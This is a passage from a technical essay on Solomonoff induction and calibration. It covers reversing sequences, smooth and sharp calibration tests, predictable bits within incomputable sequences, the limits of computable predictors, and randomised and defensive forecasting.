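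| Forecast for 1 | Share of all bits | Average forecast | Frequency of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Whenever M gives a 1 a probability above one half, the next bit is 0. M's calibration score is 0.25, while a constant forecast of one half scores zero. Yet the two predictors have the same average squared error in the limit, because M's bins separate the 1s from the 0s perfectly, which makes its refinement score zero. Every other predictor also fails on a sequence that reverses its own forecasts. Belot notes that choosing a forecast at random does not help in itself, since the source can react to whichever probability is chosen.

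A smooth test gives the opposite result. With the tent function extending 0.05 on each side, the weights of the forecasts approach 1 in a check centred at 0.50 and 0.4 in a check centred at 0.53. In both checks, forecasts just above and just below one half count almost equally, so the weighted average forecast and the weighted frequency of 1s both approach one half. A check centred at exactly 0.55 separates the two groups, because it gives weight only to forecasts above one half. But the deviations have a finite sum, so the total weight in this check never exceeds about 139, which is negligible in an endless sequence.

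M therefore passes the smooth test on this sequence. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* explains that the deterministic rules that pass this test on every sequence choose each forecast as a fixed point of a continuous function. This method does not work for a sharp test, because a sharp test jumps at its boundary.

### Three games

People discussing Solomonoff induction online have used three games to examine whether anyone can beat M on incomputable data. In the scoring game, each player states a probability for the next bit, and their score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities they gave to the bits that occurred. This score is log loss with the sign reversed, so M's score never falls more than a constant below a computable player's.

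In the betting game, each player starts with some money and can stake part of it on the next bit at even odds. If M's forecast for a 1 is q, the M player stakes a share 2q − 1 of the money on 1, or 1 − 2q on 0 when q is below one half. After n rounds, the player's money has been multiplied by 2^n M(x). The betting game is therefore equivalent to the scoring game, except that the bound is a constant factor instead of a constant difference. This factor may be large. With the 2^(−20) from before, the reversing sequence could reduce a million dollars to about one dollar, but no further.

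In the calling game, a player calls 0 or 1 each round, winning a dollar if the call is right and losing a dollar if it is wrong. On the reversing sequence, a player who always calls M's favoured bit loses a million dollars in a million rounds, while a player who always calls 1 gains or loses at most about $13,000. At any point, either "always 0" or "always 1" has no net loss. Tor Lattimore pointed out to Ebtekar that the same is true for every deterministic player, since some sequence makes all of the player's calls wrong, while one of the two constant strategies is wrong at most half the time.

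One objection is that the calling game is unfair because it turns tiny errors into full losses. M's forecasts of almost exactly one half are sensible when the data look like coin flips. The game forces the player to choose based on differences as small as 0.0000001, and someone has arranged the data so that the outcome M slightly favors never occurs. The problem would disappear if the player could decline to bet. The usual reply is that people must sometimes act, as when a doctor has to choose between two treatments and cannot choose half of each.

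Both sides have a point, and randomising the call removes much of the disagreement. Suppose the player calls 1 with a probability equal to M's forecast. On the reversing sequence, the expected loss is then 2e dollars in each round and at most about 14 dollars over the infinite game. This bound holds as long as the source reacts to the forecast and not to the random call. A large loss does not appear under squared error either, since M's total exceeds the fair coin's by at most about 10. The large loss comes from a payoff that jumps when the forecast crosses one half, as in the sharp calibration test. In his replies to Ebtekar, Hutter adds that ordinary Bayesian mixing suits log loss, and that good bounds for other losses require a different way of combining the predictors.

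### Waiting for another zero

Another example uses the Busy Beaver number BB(k), the largest number of steps taken by any program of size k that eventually stops. These numbers eventually outgrow every function that a program can calculate. The data consist of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, and so on. After each bit, the players state the probability that another 0 will ever appear, a question that no fixed number of bits can settle. The claim is that M's probability will come arbitrarily close to zero, while a mathematician who suspects the pattern will keep it above some fixed value and will be right.

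Whether the Busy Beaver runs are long enough for this depends on details such as how we measure program size, but some sequence of the same kind certainly works. Any finite string followed by 1s forever is a computable sequence, so during a long enough run of 1s, M's probability that a 0 will ever appear again falls below 1%. Suppose each run continues for 100 times as long as this takes and then ends with a 0. Then about 99% of M's forecasts that a 0 will appear again are below 1%, even though a 0 always does appear again.

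The mathematician can coherently be sure of another 0 without expecting it within any number of bits we name, although one reply in the discussion suggested that he may be inconsistent. Suppose he assigns probability 1/log₂(t + 2) to a run of more than t 1s. This probability falls to zero as t grows, so he is certain that every run will end, but after a million 1s he gives the next bit less than a one in ten million chance of being 0. His forecasts are computable, so M's log loss on the bits themselves can exceed his by at most a constant.

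M does worse than the mathematician only on the question about the unlimited future. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on distant events does not cover this sequence, because M gives it probability zero. The mathematician's advantage also depends on an assumption the data could have proved wrong. If the 1s had continued forever, he would have remained certain of another 0, while the probability M gives to another 0 would, correctly, have fallen.

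### Smooth tests on other sequences

The reversing sequence doesn't show whether M can fail a smooth test on some other sequence. In 2023 Ebtekar asked a simple version of this question on the mailing list: does the sum of M's forecasts always stay close to the number of 1s? If the forecasts settle at some value, that value must be the frequency of 1s, because otherwise Laplace's rule would eventually outperform M by more than a constant. A large gap between the sum and the number of 1s is therefore possible only if the forecasts keep fluctuating.

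He described how this might happen. Suppose a fraction f of the bits are 1s, and M's forecast is almost zero before each 0 and about f before each 1. M's log loss is then low enough to satisfy the guarantee, but its forecasts add up to about f²n instead of fn. With f = 1/2, they average 25% while half of the bits are 1s. Anyone who could see these forecasts would know the next bit. A program could try to exploit this by approximating M for a long time before each bit, so the scenario requires the approximations to rise too slowly for any computable waiting time to be long enough. Ebtekar asked whether this was possible, and nobody in the discussion answered.

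The forecasts of M′ on α behave in much this way, and smooth tests detect the shortfall, but M′ was built for α. No published work appears to show that M fails a smooth test when it is defined from an ordinary universal machine, or to prove that M passes on every sequence.

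## Predictable bits inside an otherwise unpredictable sequence

Some sequences are only partly predictable. In 00 11 00 00 11…, for example, each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, but the odd-numbered bits may follow any rule or none. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) remark in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that any child would soon predict the even-numbered bits. Whether Solomonoff induction also does so had been an open question since Hutter raised it in 2004.

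The same question arises in classification, where a predictor sees a picture of a character, names it, learns the right answer and moves on to the next picture. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule for the labels is short, but any realistic probability distribution over films would be very complicated.

### Why the general guarantees are not enough

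If a fair coin chose the odd bits, a computable environment would generate the whole sequence, and the convergence theorem would cover the even bits. The theorem does not apply if the odd bits have no computable source.

The log-loss guarantee still applies, but it limits only the total loss. A predictor that forecasts one half on every odd bit and is certain of the copy on every even bit gives each pair of bits a probability of 1/2, and M's total loss can exceed this predictor's by at most a constant. But if M gave each odd bit that occurs a probability of 60%, it could give each correct copy only about 83% forever and still satisfy the guarantee, because 0.6 × 0.833 is about 1/2.

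A mixture of two hypotheses can get stuck in this way. Under hypothesis E, the even bits are all 0 and the odd bits are coin flips. Under hypothesis O, the odd bits are all 0 and the even bits are coin flips. Each starts with weight 1/2, and the data are all zeros. The first 0 raises O's weight to 2/3, so the mixture gives the next 0 a probability of 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or 2/3. That second 0 makes the weights equal again, and the cycle repeats. The forecast for a 0 on the even bits stays at 2/3 forever, even though E started with half the weight and gives each of those zeros probability 1.

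M still learns to predict this sequence, because it also contains the hypothesis that every bit is 0. When the odd bits are incomputable, M contains no hypothesis that correctly predicts the whole sequence. Whether M learns to predict the even bits then depends on which other hypotheses it contains.

### The theorem for deterministic patterns

Lattimore and colleagues describe a pattern by a total computable rule, a program that takes any finite string and always returns 0, 1 or "no prediction". They prove that if the rule makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence and all of them are right, the probability that normalised M assigns to the correct bit tends to one at those positions, whatever the other bits are.

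The rule only has to return an answer on the initial strings of the actual sequence. For example, suppose the data consist of self-delimiting programs, each followed by the first bit of its output. Normalised M learns to predict those output bits because running each program always gives an answer. The theorem does not cover a rule that runs forever when it has no prediction. In a list that marks programs that eventually stop with 1 and the rest with 0, such a rule could predict the 1s but would run forever at the 0s. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem fails for such rules, but they leave the question open.

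The proof compares the weights of the two possible continuations. Suppose the rule requires a 1 after the string x. M's weight on the wrong continuation, x0, comes from programs that print x0 and may then print more. Another machine can run these programs, check each bit against the rule, and stop at the first violation. On that machine, each program prints x0 and halts. The violation marks the end of the output, so the programs behave like self-delimiting ones.

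Let m(y) be the total weight of the self-delimiting programs that print exactly y and stop, which is 2^(−K(y)) up to a constant factor. As shown above, M(x0) is at most a constant times m(x0). Changing the last bit of a string changes its complexity by at most a constant, so m(x0) and m(x1) agree up to a constant factor. But M(x1) also includes the weight of every program that prints x1 and then continues. In 2010 Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky proved that m(y)/M(y) tends to zero along the initial strings of any infinite sequence. M(x0), the weight of the wrong bit, therefore becomes negligible compared with M(x1), the weight of the right one.

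The ratio need not shrink for strings that are not all prefixes of one sequence. Andreev and Kumok (2014), in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes x of some binary sequence*, note that the ratio stays above a fixed positive number for the strings 1, 01, 001, 0001 and so on. Lempp and his colleagues never published their proof, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's own bound on the squared errors, described below, implies the convergence theorem for total rules without that proof.

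### What normalisation changes

Normalised M's forecast depends only on the ratio of M(x0) to M(x1), while the raw forecast also depends on the programs that print x and then nothing more. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence of repeated bits on which those programs keep so much weight that the raw probability of the correct even bit does not tend to one.

The first step is to construct a string z after which M gives little probability to either next bit. For a fixed number n, z starts empty, and a program computes rising lower bounds for M(z0) and M(z1). When the bound for one bit passes 2^(−n), the program adds the other bit to z. Each addition excludes at least 2^(−n) of the weight, so the process must stop, and M(z0) and M(z1) are then both at most 2^(−n). But M(z) is at least about 2^(−K(n)), because a program that includes a shortest description of n can carry out this process,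 print z and then run forever without printing more. If n is 100 and K(n) is 20, the raw forecasts for 0 and 1 after z add up to at most 2^(−79), leaving out the constant.

We build the sequence by joining such strings for larger and larger n and then doubling every bit. The raw forecast for the correct even bit does stay above some positive constant, because we can turn any program that prints a doubled string up to an odd bit into one that also prints that bit's copy.

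The raw forecasts might be 0.3 for the correct bit and 0.0003 for the wrong one. A calibration table would then show events forecast at 30% happening every time. Normalisation raises the forecast for the correct bit to 0.999. It makes the forecasts no harder to compute, since the raw and normalised forecasts are both limit computable. Bauwens and Kuznetsov count any dominant lower semicomputable semimeasure as a version of M, and they think the raw forecasts fail for some versions but not all.

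### The size of the errors

Call the normalised probability of the wrong bit the error. As before, the total error stays below a fixed limit if a program prints the whole sequence. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether a similar limit, proportional to the complexity of the rule, holds for patterns. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that it does not, although the squared errors do have a finite sum. Their results, leaving out constant factors, are:

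| What a k-bit program computes | Sum of errors over N bits | Sum of squared errors, over the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Any total rule for some of the bits | Can reach log N/(log log N)²; at most k² 2^k (log N)² (log log N)² | At most k⁴ 4^k |
| A classification rule that runs within a fixed computable time limit | Can reach log N/(log log N)² | At most k³ (log k)⁴ |

The lower bound holds for infinitely many lengths N, and the worst string may be different for each length. The bound applies even to the pattern "every second bit is 0" and to the classification rule that gives every input the label 0. In classification, N counts labels.

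The limit on the squared errors grows much faster with k for general patterns than for classification. Increasing k from 100 to 110 multiplies the limit for general patterns by more than a million, while doubling k from 100 to 200 multiplies the limit for classification by about 14. The constant factor in the classification result depends on the time limit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial limit also holds for general patterns.

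### A game between Alice and Bob

The proofs use a game that Andreev and Kumok devised, played on the tree of all finite strings. Bob sends a flow of at most one unit into the empty string. From each string, he can pass on up to as much flow as arrives there, split between the two strings that are one bit longer. Alice places weights on the strings, totaling at most 1. They take turns and may only increase their amounts. Alice wins if, along some path, the ratios of her weight to Bob's flow add up to more than a target s.

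Alice's weight on a string is the probability that M assigns to that string followed by the wrong bit. These weights add up to at most 1, because a sequence can break the pattern for the first time only once. Bob's flow corresponds to a hypothesis that respects the pattern, and the ratios correspond to the errors. The players may only increase their amounts because a program can only approximate M from below.

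If Bob has a computable winning strategy, he can play it against the rising approximations to M's probabilities. His flow is then a lower semicomputable hypothesis, which M includes with weight about 2^(−K), where K is the complexity of the pattern. M's errors are therefore at most about 2^K times the ratios in the game, which makes the bound for general patterns exponential in K. If Alice has a computable winning strategy, she can play it with M's probabilities serving as Bob's moves. M must then assign the wrong bits at least a fixed fraction of the weights she places.

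If Alice had to place all her weight at once, Bob could keep the sum at or below 1 by dividing the flow at each branch in proportion to the weight beyond it. She can do better by keeping some in reserve. In Andreev and Kumok's small example, she puts 1/4 on the string 0 and 1/4 on 00, and keeps 1/2. Her next move depends on Bob's reply:

| Bob's flow to 0 | Alice's next move | Sum she reaches |
|---|---|---|
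| Less than 1/2 | None needed | More than 1 |
| Exactly 1/2, all sent on to 00 | Puts 1/2 on 01 | At least 5/4 |
| More than 1/2 | Puts 1/2 on 1 | More than 1 |

If Bob sends 1/2 to 0 but less than that to 00, the sum already exceeds 1. The reserve is a threat because Bob cannot send much flow to one side without exposing the other. By repeating this idea in smaller parts of the tree, Alice can reach any target, but the length of the strings she needs grows exponentially with the target, so with N bits she can reach a sum of about log N. Her strategy depends on N, so M includes it only with a weight of about 2^(−K(N)). For suitable values of N, this weakens the lower bound by no more than the factor (log log N)².

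When the ratios are squared, Bob can defend himself. First he fixes a number C and prevents any path from having C strings with ratios above 1/C. If C such strings appear on a path, he sends just enough extra flow through all of them to bring one ratio down to 1/C. An extra flow of δ covers δ/C of Alice's weight at each of the C strings, or δ in total. Since she can place a total weight of at most 1, Bob never needs more than one unit of flow.

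With slightly larger allowances, he can do this at every scale at once. For each i, fewer than i(i + 1)2^i strings on a path then have ratios between 2^(−i) and 2^(1−i). These strings add at most 4i(i + 1)/2^i to the sum of the squared ratios, which totals at most 32 over all i. They can add up to 2i(i + 1) to the sum of the ratios themselves, so the same count gives no finite bound on that sum. The few ratios above 1 need a small adjustment to the flow.

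For classification, Bob faces about 2^k possible rules. They all make predictions at the same positions, the labels, so he can group them with an older method called the halving algorithm, which follows the label that most of the remaining rules predict. Whenever the true rule disagrees with the majority, at least half of the remaining rules drop out, so the majority can be wrong at most about k times. Bob can therefore use k copies of the game instead of 2^k. The time limit lets a program list the possible rules, since it can give a default label whenever a rule takes too long.

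### Calibration on the predictable bits

The squared errors have a finite sum, so the errors tend to zero. Normalised M is therefore calibrated in the long run on the predictable bits, and on any infinite selection of them.

The slow divergence affects M's predicted number of violations, which is the sum of the probabilities it gives to the wrong bits. On some partly patterned sequences, this sum grows without limit even though no violation ever occurs. For example, Andreev and Kumok construct an infinite sequence along which the sum of m(x)/M(x) is infinite. If we insert a 0 after each of its bits, a short calculation shows that the probabilities M gives to a 1 in those positions also have an infinite sum.

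This miscalibration is very mild. Without its constant factor, the lower bound log N/(log log N)² is about 1.1 for a million bits, 1.4 for a trillion and 10 for 10^308, using base-2 logarithms. M still gives the predictable bits slightly too little probability, but for a pattern that fixes every second bit, the upper bound implies that the average error per forecast shrinks at least as fast as (log N)²(log log N)²/N.

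If M's total error on the predictable bits is infinite, its log loss on them is infinite too. The log-loss guarantee then implies that M outperforms a fair-coin predictor on the other bits by an unlimited amount. If those bits are real coin flips, this happens with probability zero.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov describe a variant for classification that avoids the problem. It takes the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels, so no hypothesis can gain weight by predicting the inputs. If a k-bit program computes the labels from the inputs, the variant's total error is at most k ln 2 plus a constant.

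### Garrabrant's question about coin flips

Scott Garrabrant asked about a random version of the problem, in which a fair coin determines the odd bits and an adversary chooses the even ones. The adversary sees the earlier bits but not the future flips, and its method may be incomputable. The question is whether M's forecasts for the coin flips tend to one half.

The theorem for deterministic patterns doesn't answer this, because its proof relies on detecting a wrong bit. If a program copies a bit incorrectly, it breaks the rule, and a machine can stop it there. With a coin flip, both 0 and 1 are allowed, so the machine has no error to detect. The game has the same limitation, since Alice's weights represent probability assigned to departures from the pattern.

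Some adversaries do not spoil M's forecasts for the coin flips. If the adversary is computable, the convergence theorem covers the whole sequence. Another example is an adversary who always picks the even bit to which normalised M assigns the lower probability. M then does no better than a fair-coin predictor on the even bits, so by the log-loss guarantee its expected excess loss on the flips is at most a constant. Its forecasts for the flips therefore tend to one half with probability one.

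To spoil M's forecasts of the coin flips, an adversary would have to choose even bits that M predicts better than any program can. Suppose some hypothesis in M gives each even bit that occurs a probability of 60%, while competing hypotheses give it 50%. It could forecast 78% for a 1 on every coin flip and still predict the whole sequence as well as they do on average, because its gains on the even bits would offset its losses on the flips. Nobody has shown whether there is an adversary for which M contains such a hypothesis.

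A proof would be easy if M dominated the hypothesis that forecasts one half on the coin flips and copies normalised M's forecasts on the adversary's even bits. This hypothesis and normalised M would have the same loss on the even bits, so dominance would limit M's excess loss on the flips alone. But M's forecasts are only limit computable, so M is not guaranteed to dominate a hypothesis built from them.

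Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, makes this argument work for a different predictor. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that programs can use to check whether a given program's probability of outputting a 1 is above a given threshold, even if the program being checked uses the same device. When the probability exactly equals the threshold, the device may answer at random, which avoids contradictions. With this device, the hypotheses in the mixture can use the mixture's own forecasts, so the mixture includes the hypothesis needed for the proof.

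This predictor's forecasts for the coin flips tend to one half with probability one, whatever the adversary does. The same holds for any computable rule that fixes the probabilities of some bits and leaves the rest open. The expected sum of squared errors on those bits is at most (K ln 2)/2 plus a constant, where K is now the complexity of the rule. Kusum also proves that the predictor passes smooth calibration tests with computable weights on every sequence, provided the total weight in the test grows without limit. This proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that shifts each forecast slightly to correct a suspected bias.

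Neither result covers ordinary Solomonoff induction. Lattimore and colleagues listed the extension to random patterns as an open problem in 2011, and Kusum states that the new theorem "does not resolve the question for the ordinary predictor". Garrabrant's question remains open for normalised M.

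## Why no computable predictor is calibrated in every computable environment

M is calibrated in every computable environment, but no program can compute it. Every computable predictor, including any practical approximation to M, is miscalibrated in at least one computable environment.

### Reversing a computable predictor

For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence in which the next bit is 0 if the predictor's forecast for a 1 is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. A program can print this sequence by running the predictor at each step, so the sequence is a computable environment. The same construction applied to M gives a sequence that no program can print. Suppose we test the computable predictor on its sequence with a sharp test that has two bins, divided at one half. Every forecast in the upper bin is followed by a 0 and every forecast in the lower bin by a 1, so the average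 gap in each bin is at least one half.

Laplace's rule gives a simple example. Its first forecast is 1/2, so the first bit is 0. The next forecast is 1/3, so the second bit is 1. The forecasts continue 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, and the reversing sequence is 010101…. M soon predicts this sequence almost perfectly, while Laplace's rule keeps alternating between a forecast of 1/2 and one that slightly favours the wrong bit.

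Some computable predictors produce only approximations of their forecasts, and no program can always decide whether the exact forecast is at least one half. The construction still works with forecasts calculated to within 0.01. The program prints a 0 if the calculated probability of a 1 is at least one half, and a 1 otherwise, so the predictor gives each printed bit a probability of at most 0.51.

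A smooth test does not remove the problem if the tester may also use any computable selection rule. For example, the tester can select the positions where the reversing sequence has a 0. This rule does not use the forecasts, so the boundaries between bins make no difference. The predictor gives a 1 a probability of at least 0.49 at every selected position, yet every selected bit is 0. If the sequence has only finitely many 0s, the tester can select the 1s instead. For the sequence that reverses M, the corresponding rule is incomputable.

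In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. As Sterkenburg restates it, Putnam required a universal method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, but no method can meet both requirements.

Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, used the same kind of argument to prove that no prior produces forecasts that remain calibrated whatever the data. Dawid's reply, printed directly after Oakes's note, used the rule above. Anyone who can run the forecaster can perfectly predict the sequence this rule generates, but the forecaster never assigns the correct bit a probability above one half.

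M meets Putnam's first requirement only because it violates the second. A program can approximate M's forecasts, but a user must eventually stop the calculation and act on the current value. Sterkenburg points out that if a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can make that decision, the user has no usable method. More powerful machines would not help either. A machine with the answers to the halting problem could run M, but it could also generate sequences that defeat any predictor it can run.

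### Forecasters that pass the same tests

A computable predictor can still be calibrated on a particular sequence. Dawid (1985) proves in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* that if two computable forecasters both pass every computable calibration test on the same sequence, their forecasts agree in the limit.

To see why, suppose one forecaster's probability for a 1 exceeds the other's by more than 0.05 infinitely often. A program can run both forecasters and select bits where it finds such a difference. The frequency of 1s on the selected bits would have to match both forecasters' average probabilities, which is impossible because those averages stay at least 0.05 apart. Unlike the similar argument for M, this one needs no true probability, because the selection rule compares only the two forecasters.

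Dawid treats the forecasts that the forecasters agree on as objective probabilities for that sequence, relative to the information they use. For example, someone who knows only past rainfall might settle on a 30% chance of rain every day. Someone who also has a barometer might say 70% on a third of the days and 10% on the rest. Both can be right, because the first forecaster's tests cannot use the barometer.

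The theorem does not guarantee that even one computable forecaster will pass. If a computable environment μ generates the data, μ's own probabilities pass with probability one, so the forecasts of any other computable forecaster that passes must approach them. M's forecasts approach μ's probabilities for every such μ, whereas every computable forecaster fails to do so for some μ.

### A mixture of two coins

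A mixture with too few hypotheses can be badly wrong even on ordinary data from a source that doesn't react to its forecasts. Suppose a predictor gives equal starting weight to two hypotheses, that a coin has bias 0.1 and that it has bias 0.9, but the coin is fair.

Each 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.9 coin by 9, and each 0 divides them by 9. The forecast therefore depends only on d, the number of 1s minus the number of 0s:

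forecast = 0.1 + 0.8/(1 + 9^(−d)).

After 100 flips, d is even, and the possible forecasts are:

| d | Forecast for a 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 2 or −2 | 0.890 or 0.110 | 0.16 |
| At least 4 or at most −4 | Within 0.001 of 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.76 |

As the flips continue, d is near zero a shrinking share of the time, so almost all the forecasts are close to 0.1 or 0.9. But half of the bits that follow each kind of forecast are 1s, which leaves a gap of 0.4 in both rows of the calibration table. The predictor nearly always gives one coin a high probability, although which coin that is changes over time. Its average log loss approaches 1.20 per flip, compared with 0.69 for a predictor that always forecasts one half.

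Including the right hypothesis fixes this, even if it starts with very little weight. If the mixture contains a fair coin with a starting weight of one in a billion, the fair coin usually outweighs the other two hypotheses within about 100 flips. M includes the right hypothesis for every computable source, but a computable mixture always leaves out at least one computable environment. Otherwise its predictions would converge on the sequence built to reverse them, which is impossible.

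### Programs with a time limit

Another way to approximate M is to keep all the programs but limit their running time. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) describes a computable sequence on which such a mixture settles on the wrong probabilities.

He supposes that there is a function f with values 0 and 1 that takes about 2^n steps to compute at n. No program with less time can predict f(n) better than by treating it as a coin that lands 1 with probability 1/3. The even-numbered bits of the sequence are values of f, so bit 2k is f(2k). The odd-numbered bits combine two values:

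bit 2k + 1 = f(2k + 1) XOR f(10^k),

where XOR gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same. A program has about n² steps to predict bit n. This is too little time to compute f(n), so the right forecast for a 1 is 1/3 on the even bits. On the odd bits it is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 4/9.

The forecasts go wrong at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. For k = 3, bit 7 is f(7) XOR f(1,000), and bit 1,000 is f(1,000). A program has about 49 steps for bit 7, but computing f(7) takes 128 steps, so it has to guess. By bit 1,000 it has a million steps and can compute f(7). But it still cannot compute f(1,000), so it cannot check its guess for bit 7.

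The programs in this mixture may guess at random, but each must output either 0 or 1. If f(7) = 0, bits 7 and 1,000 are equal, so a program that guesses different values for them is wrong about one of them. A program that repeats its guess for bit 7 is right about bit 1,000 whenever it was right about bit 7. If f(7) = 1, the two bits differ, so the program should reverse its guess.

Once the true bits are known, a program that makes a new guess for bit 1,000, giving a 1 the correct probability of 1/3, loses weight relative to one that reuses its earlier guess. Its relative weight falls by a factor of 3 if the bit is 1 and 1.5 if the bit is 0, so after ten such positions it has fallen by a factor of at least 57. The programs that reuse their guesses therefore dominate the mixture. Since 4/9 of their guesses for bit 7 were 1s, the mixture's forecast for bit 1,000 is 4/9 or 5/9, depending on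 f(7).

At these positions, a third of the bits are 1s, while the forecasts average about 0.48. This gap of about 0.15 shows up in a test that selects the powers of ten, but barely in a table of all the bits, because such positions are so rare. Garrabrant observes that a guess made without knowing f(7) should not affect a later forecast for f(1,000). The problem disappears without the time limit, because the whole sequence is computable and M eventually assigns each correct bit a probability near 1.

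### Neural networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to approximate M with neural networks. They ran random programs on a universal machine, stopped them after a limited number of steps, and trained networks to predict the outputs under log loss. With unlimited programs, running time and data, and a network able to represent and learn the result, this training would produce normalised M. They call the assumptions about the network unrealistic.

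In their experiments, larger networks performed better, and large Transformers trained on the program outputs could apply some of what they had learned to other prediction tasks. In 2026 Sterkenburg cited several later papers that use Solomonoff induction to try to understand deep learning. A trained network that runs on a computer is still a computable predictor, so some computable sequence always goes against its forecasts.

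### Randomised forecasts

A source can reverse a forecast only if it can compute the forecast in advance. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) prevent this by having the forecaster choose at random. For example, it might announce 70% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. The source's next bit may depend on these probabilities, but not on which forecast is drawn. Foster and Vohra proved that for any positive tolerance, some randomised forecaster is calibrated to within that tolerance on every sequence, with probability tending to one.

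One such method allows only forecasts on a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each value it records an error, the number of 1s that have followed that forecast minus the number expected. Suppose that 0.4 has an error of +6 and 0.5 has an error of −3. The squares of these errors add up to 45. The method announces 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3, which makes the average of the two errors zero. The new sum of squares would be:

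| Forecast | If the next bit is 1 | If the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for certain | 52.6 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 for certain | 42.3 | 48.3 |
| Random choice, on average | 45.7 | 45.6 |

A source with access to the forecast could produce the worse outcome and raise the sum to 52.6 or 48.3. When the forecast is chosen at random, the two outcomes are almost equally good for the forecaster. The error at 0 is never negative and the error at 1 is never positive. If some value has an error of exactly zero, the method can announce that value. Otherwise the sign must change between two neighbouring values, which form a suitable pair. On a finer grid, the errors grow more slowly relative to the number of bits.

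This forecaster passes sharp tests on sequences where M fails them, including the sequence that reverses M's forecasts. But a forecaster can satisfy the guarantee without learning anything, since a constant forecast of one half satisfies the guarantee on 010101….

Ehud Lehrer, and later Alvaro Sandroni and colleagues, extended the result to tests that also depend on earlier bits. Their forecasters can pass any given countable list of such tests. If the list includes "select the even-numbered bits" and "select the odd-numbered bits", a forecaster who always announces one half no longer passes on the sequence 010101….

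V'yugin proves that no computable randomised forecaster can pass all the computable tests of this kind. He constructs a program that turns coin flips into a sequence and has only a small chance of ever stopping. For every computable randomised forecaster, there is then a computable selection rule for which the average gap between forecasts and outcomes is at least 1/16 infinitely often, in one of the two bins divided at one half. This holds with probability one over the forecaster's random choices. The proof is consistent with the earlier result because no program can list exactly the rules that always return an answer.

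The program must have some chance of stopping printing. If it were certain to print forever, its output would have a computable distribution, and that distribution's own probabilities would pass every computable test by Dawid's 1982 theorem.

M succeeds on V'yugin's source because of dominance. The probability that his program's output starts with x is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so M includes it with positive weight. Among the runs that never stop, the output sequence has a true distribution, which may be incomputable. Normalised M gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of its probability under that distribution. The convergence proof needs only this bound, so M's forecasts approach the true probabilities with probability one, and M passes every computable selection rule.

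### How fast the calibration error can shrink

For each forecast value used, the calibration error is the absolute difference between the number of 1s that occurred when that value was forecast and the sum of those forecasts. The total calibration error after T bits is the sum of these differences. In the standard setting, the forecaster chooses each forecast at the same time as an adversary chooses the bit. Foster and Vohra's method keeps the expected total error below a constant times T^(2/3). Ignoring the constant, this bound is 10,000 for a million bits, or 0.01 per bit.

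The exponent comes from the choice of grid. With 100 possible forecasts, rounding to the grid can add an error of 0.01 on each of the million bits, or 10,000 in total. If the forecasts are spread evenly, each value is used 10,000 times and has a chance error of about 100. Across the 100 values, these chance errors also add up to about 10,000. A finer grid would reduce the rounding error but increase the total chance error.

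For over two decades nobody improved the exponent. Dagan and colleagues then proved in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) that some exponent below 2/3 is possible, but did not specify it. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026) studies how far the exponent can fall, and *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm that achieves an exponent below 2/3.

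Fair coin flips alone force any method into an error of order √T, or about 1,000 for a million bits. Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant proved in 2021 that a suitable adversary can force a larger error, of order T^0.528. Dagan and colleagues raised the exponent to 0.54389, which gives about 1,800 for a million bits. The best possible exponent therefore lies between 0.54389 and 2/3.

A forecaster can achieve a smaller error when the tests are smooth. Qiao and Letian Zheng showed in 2024 that a forecaster can keep the smooth calibration error to order √T. They also proved a lower bound of order T^(1/3), using an adversary who produces fair flips until a time that depends on the history and then repeats one outcome. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) reports a lower bound that closes this gap.

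All these rates hold even for the worst possible source. M has no such guarantee, but it does much better on simple sequences. For example, if a 100-bit program prints the sequence, M's total error stays below the earlier limit of about 69, however large T becomes.

### Smooth tests without randomness

Sham Kakade and Dean Foster proved in 2004 that a deterministic forecaster can pass smooth tests on every sequence, and Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues developed a similar method called defensive forecasting.

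Before each bit, the forecaster calculates a surplus S(q) for every possible forecast q. S(q) is the number of earlier 1s minus the number expected, with each earlier bit weighted by how close its forecast was to q. A positive S(q) means forecasts near q have been too low. The forecaster announces a q where S(q) is zero. If S is positive everywhere, it announces 1, and if S is negative everywhere, it announces 0.

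Neither outcome can then systematically increase the existing error. If S is zero at the forecast, neither bit adds to that error. If S is positive everywhere, a forecast of 1 cannot increase the surplus of 1s. The method needs S to change continuously with q, so it does not work for sharp tests. With tent-shaped weights, the square of a suitable overall error grows by at most one per bit. The error after T bits is therefore at most √T, or 0.001 per bit for a million bits.

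Defensive forecasting is computable and guarantees smooth calibration on every sequence, a guarantee nobody has proved for M. But on its own reversing sequence, it never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, while M's probability for the correct bit approaches one.

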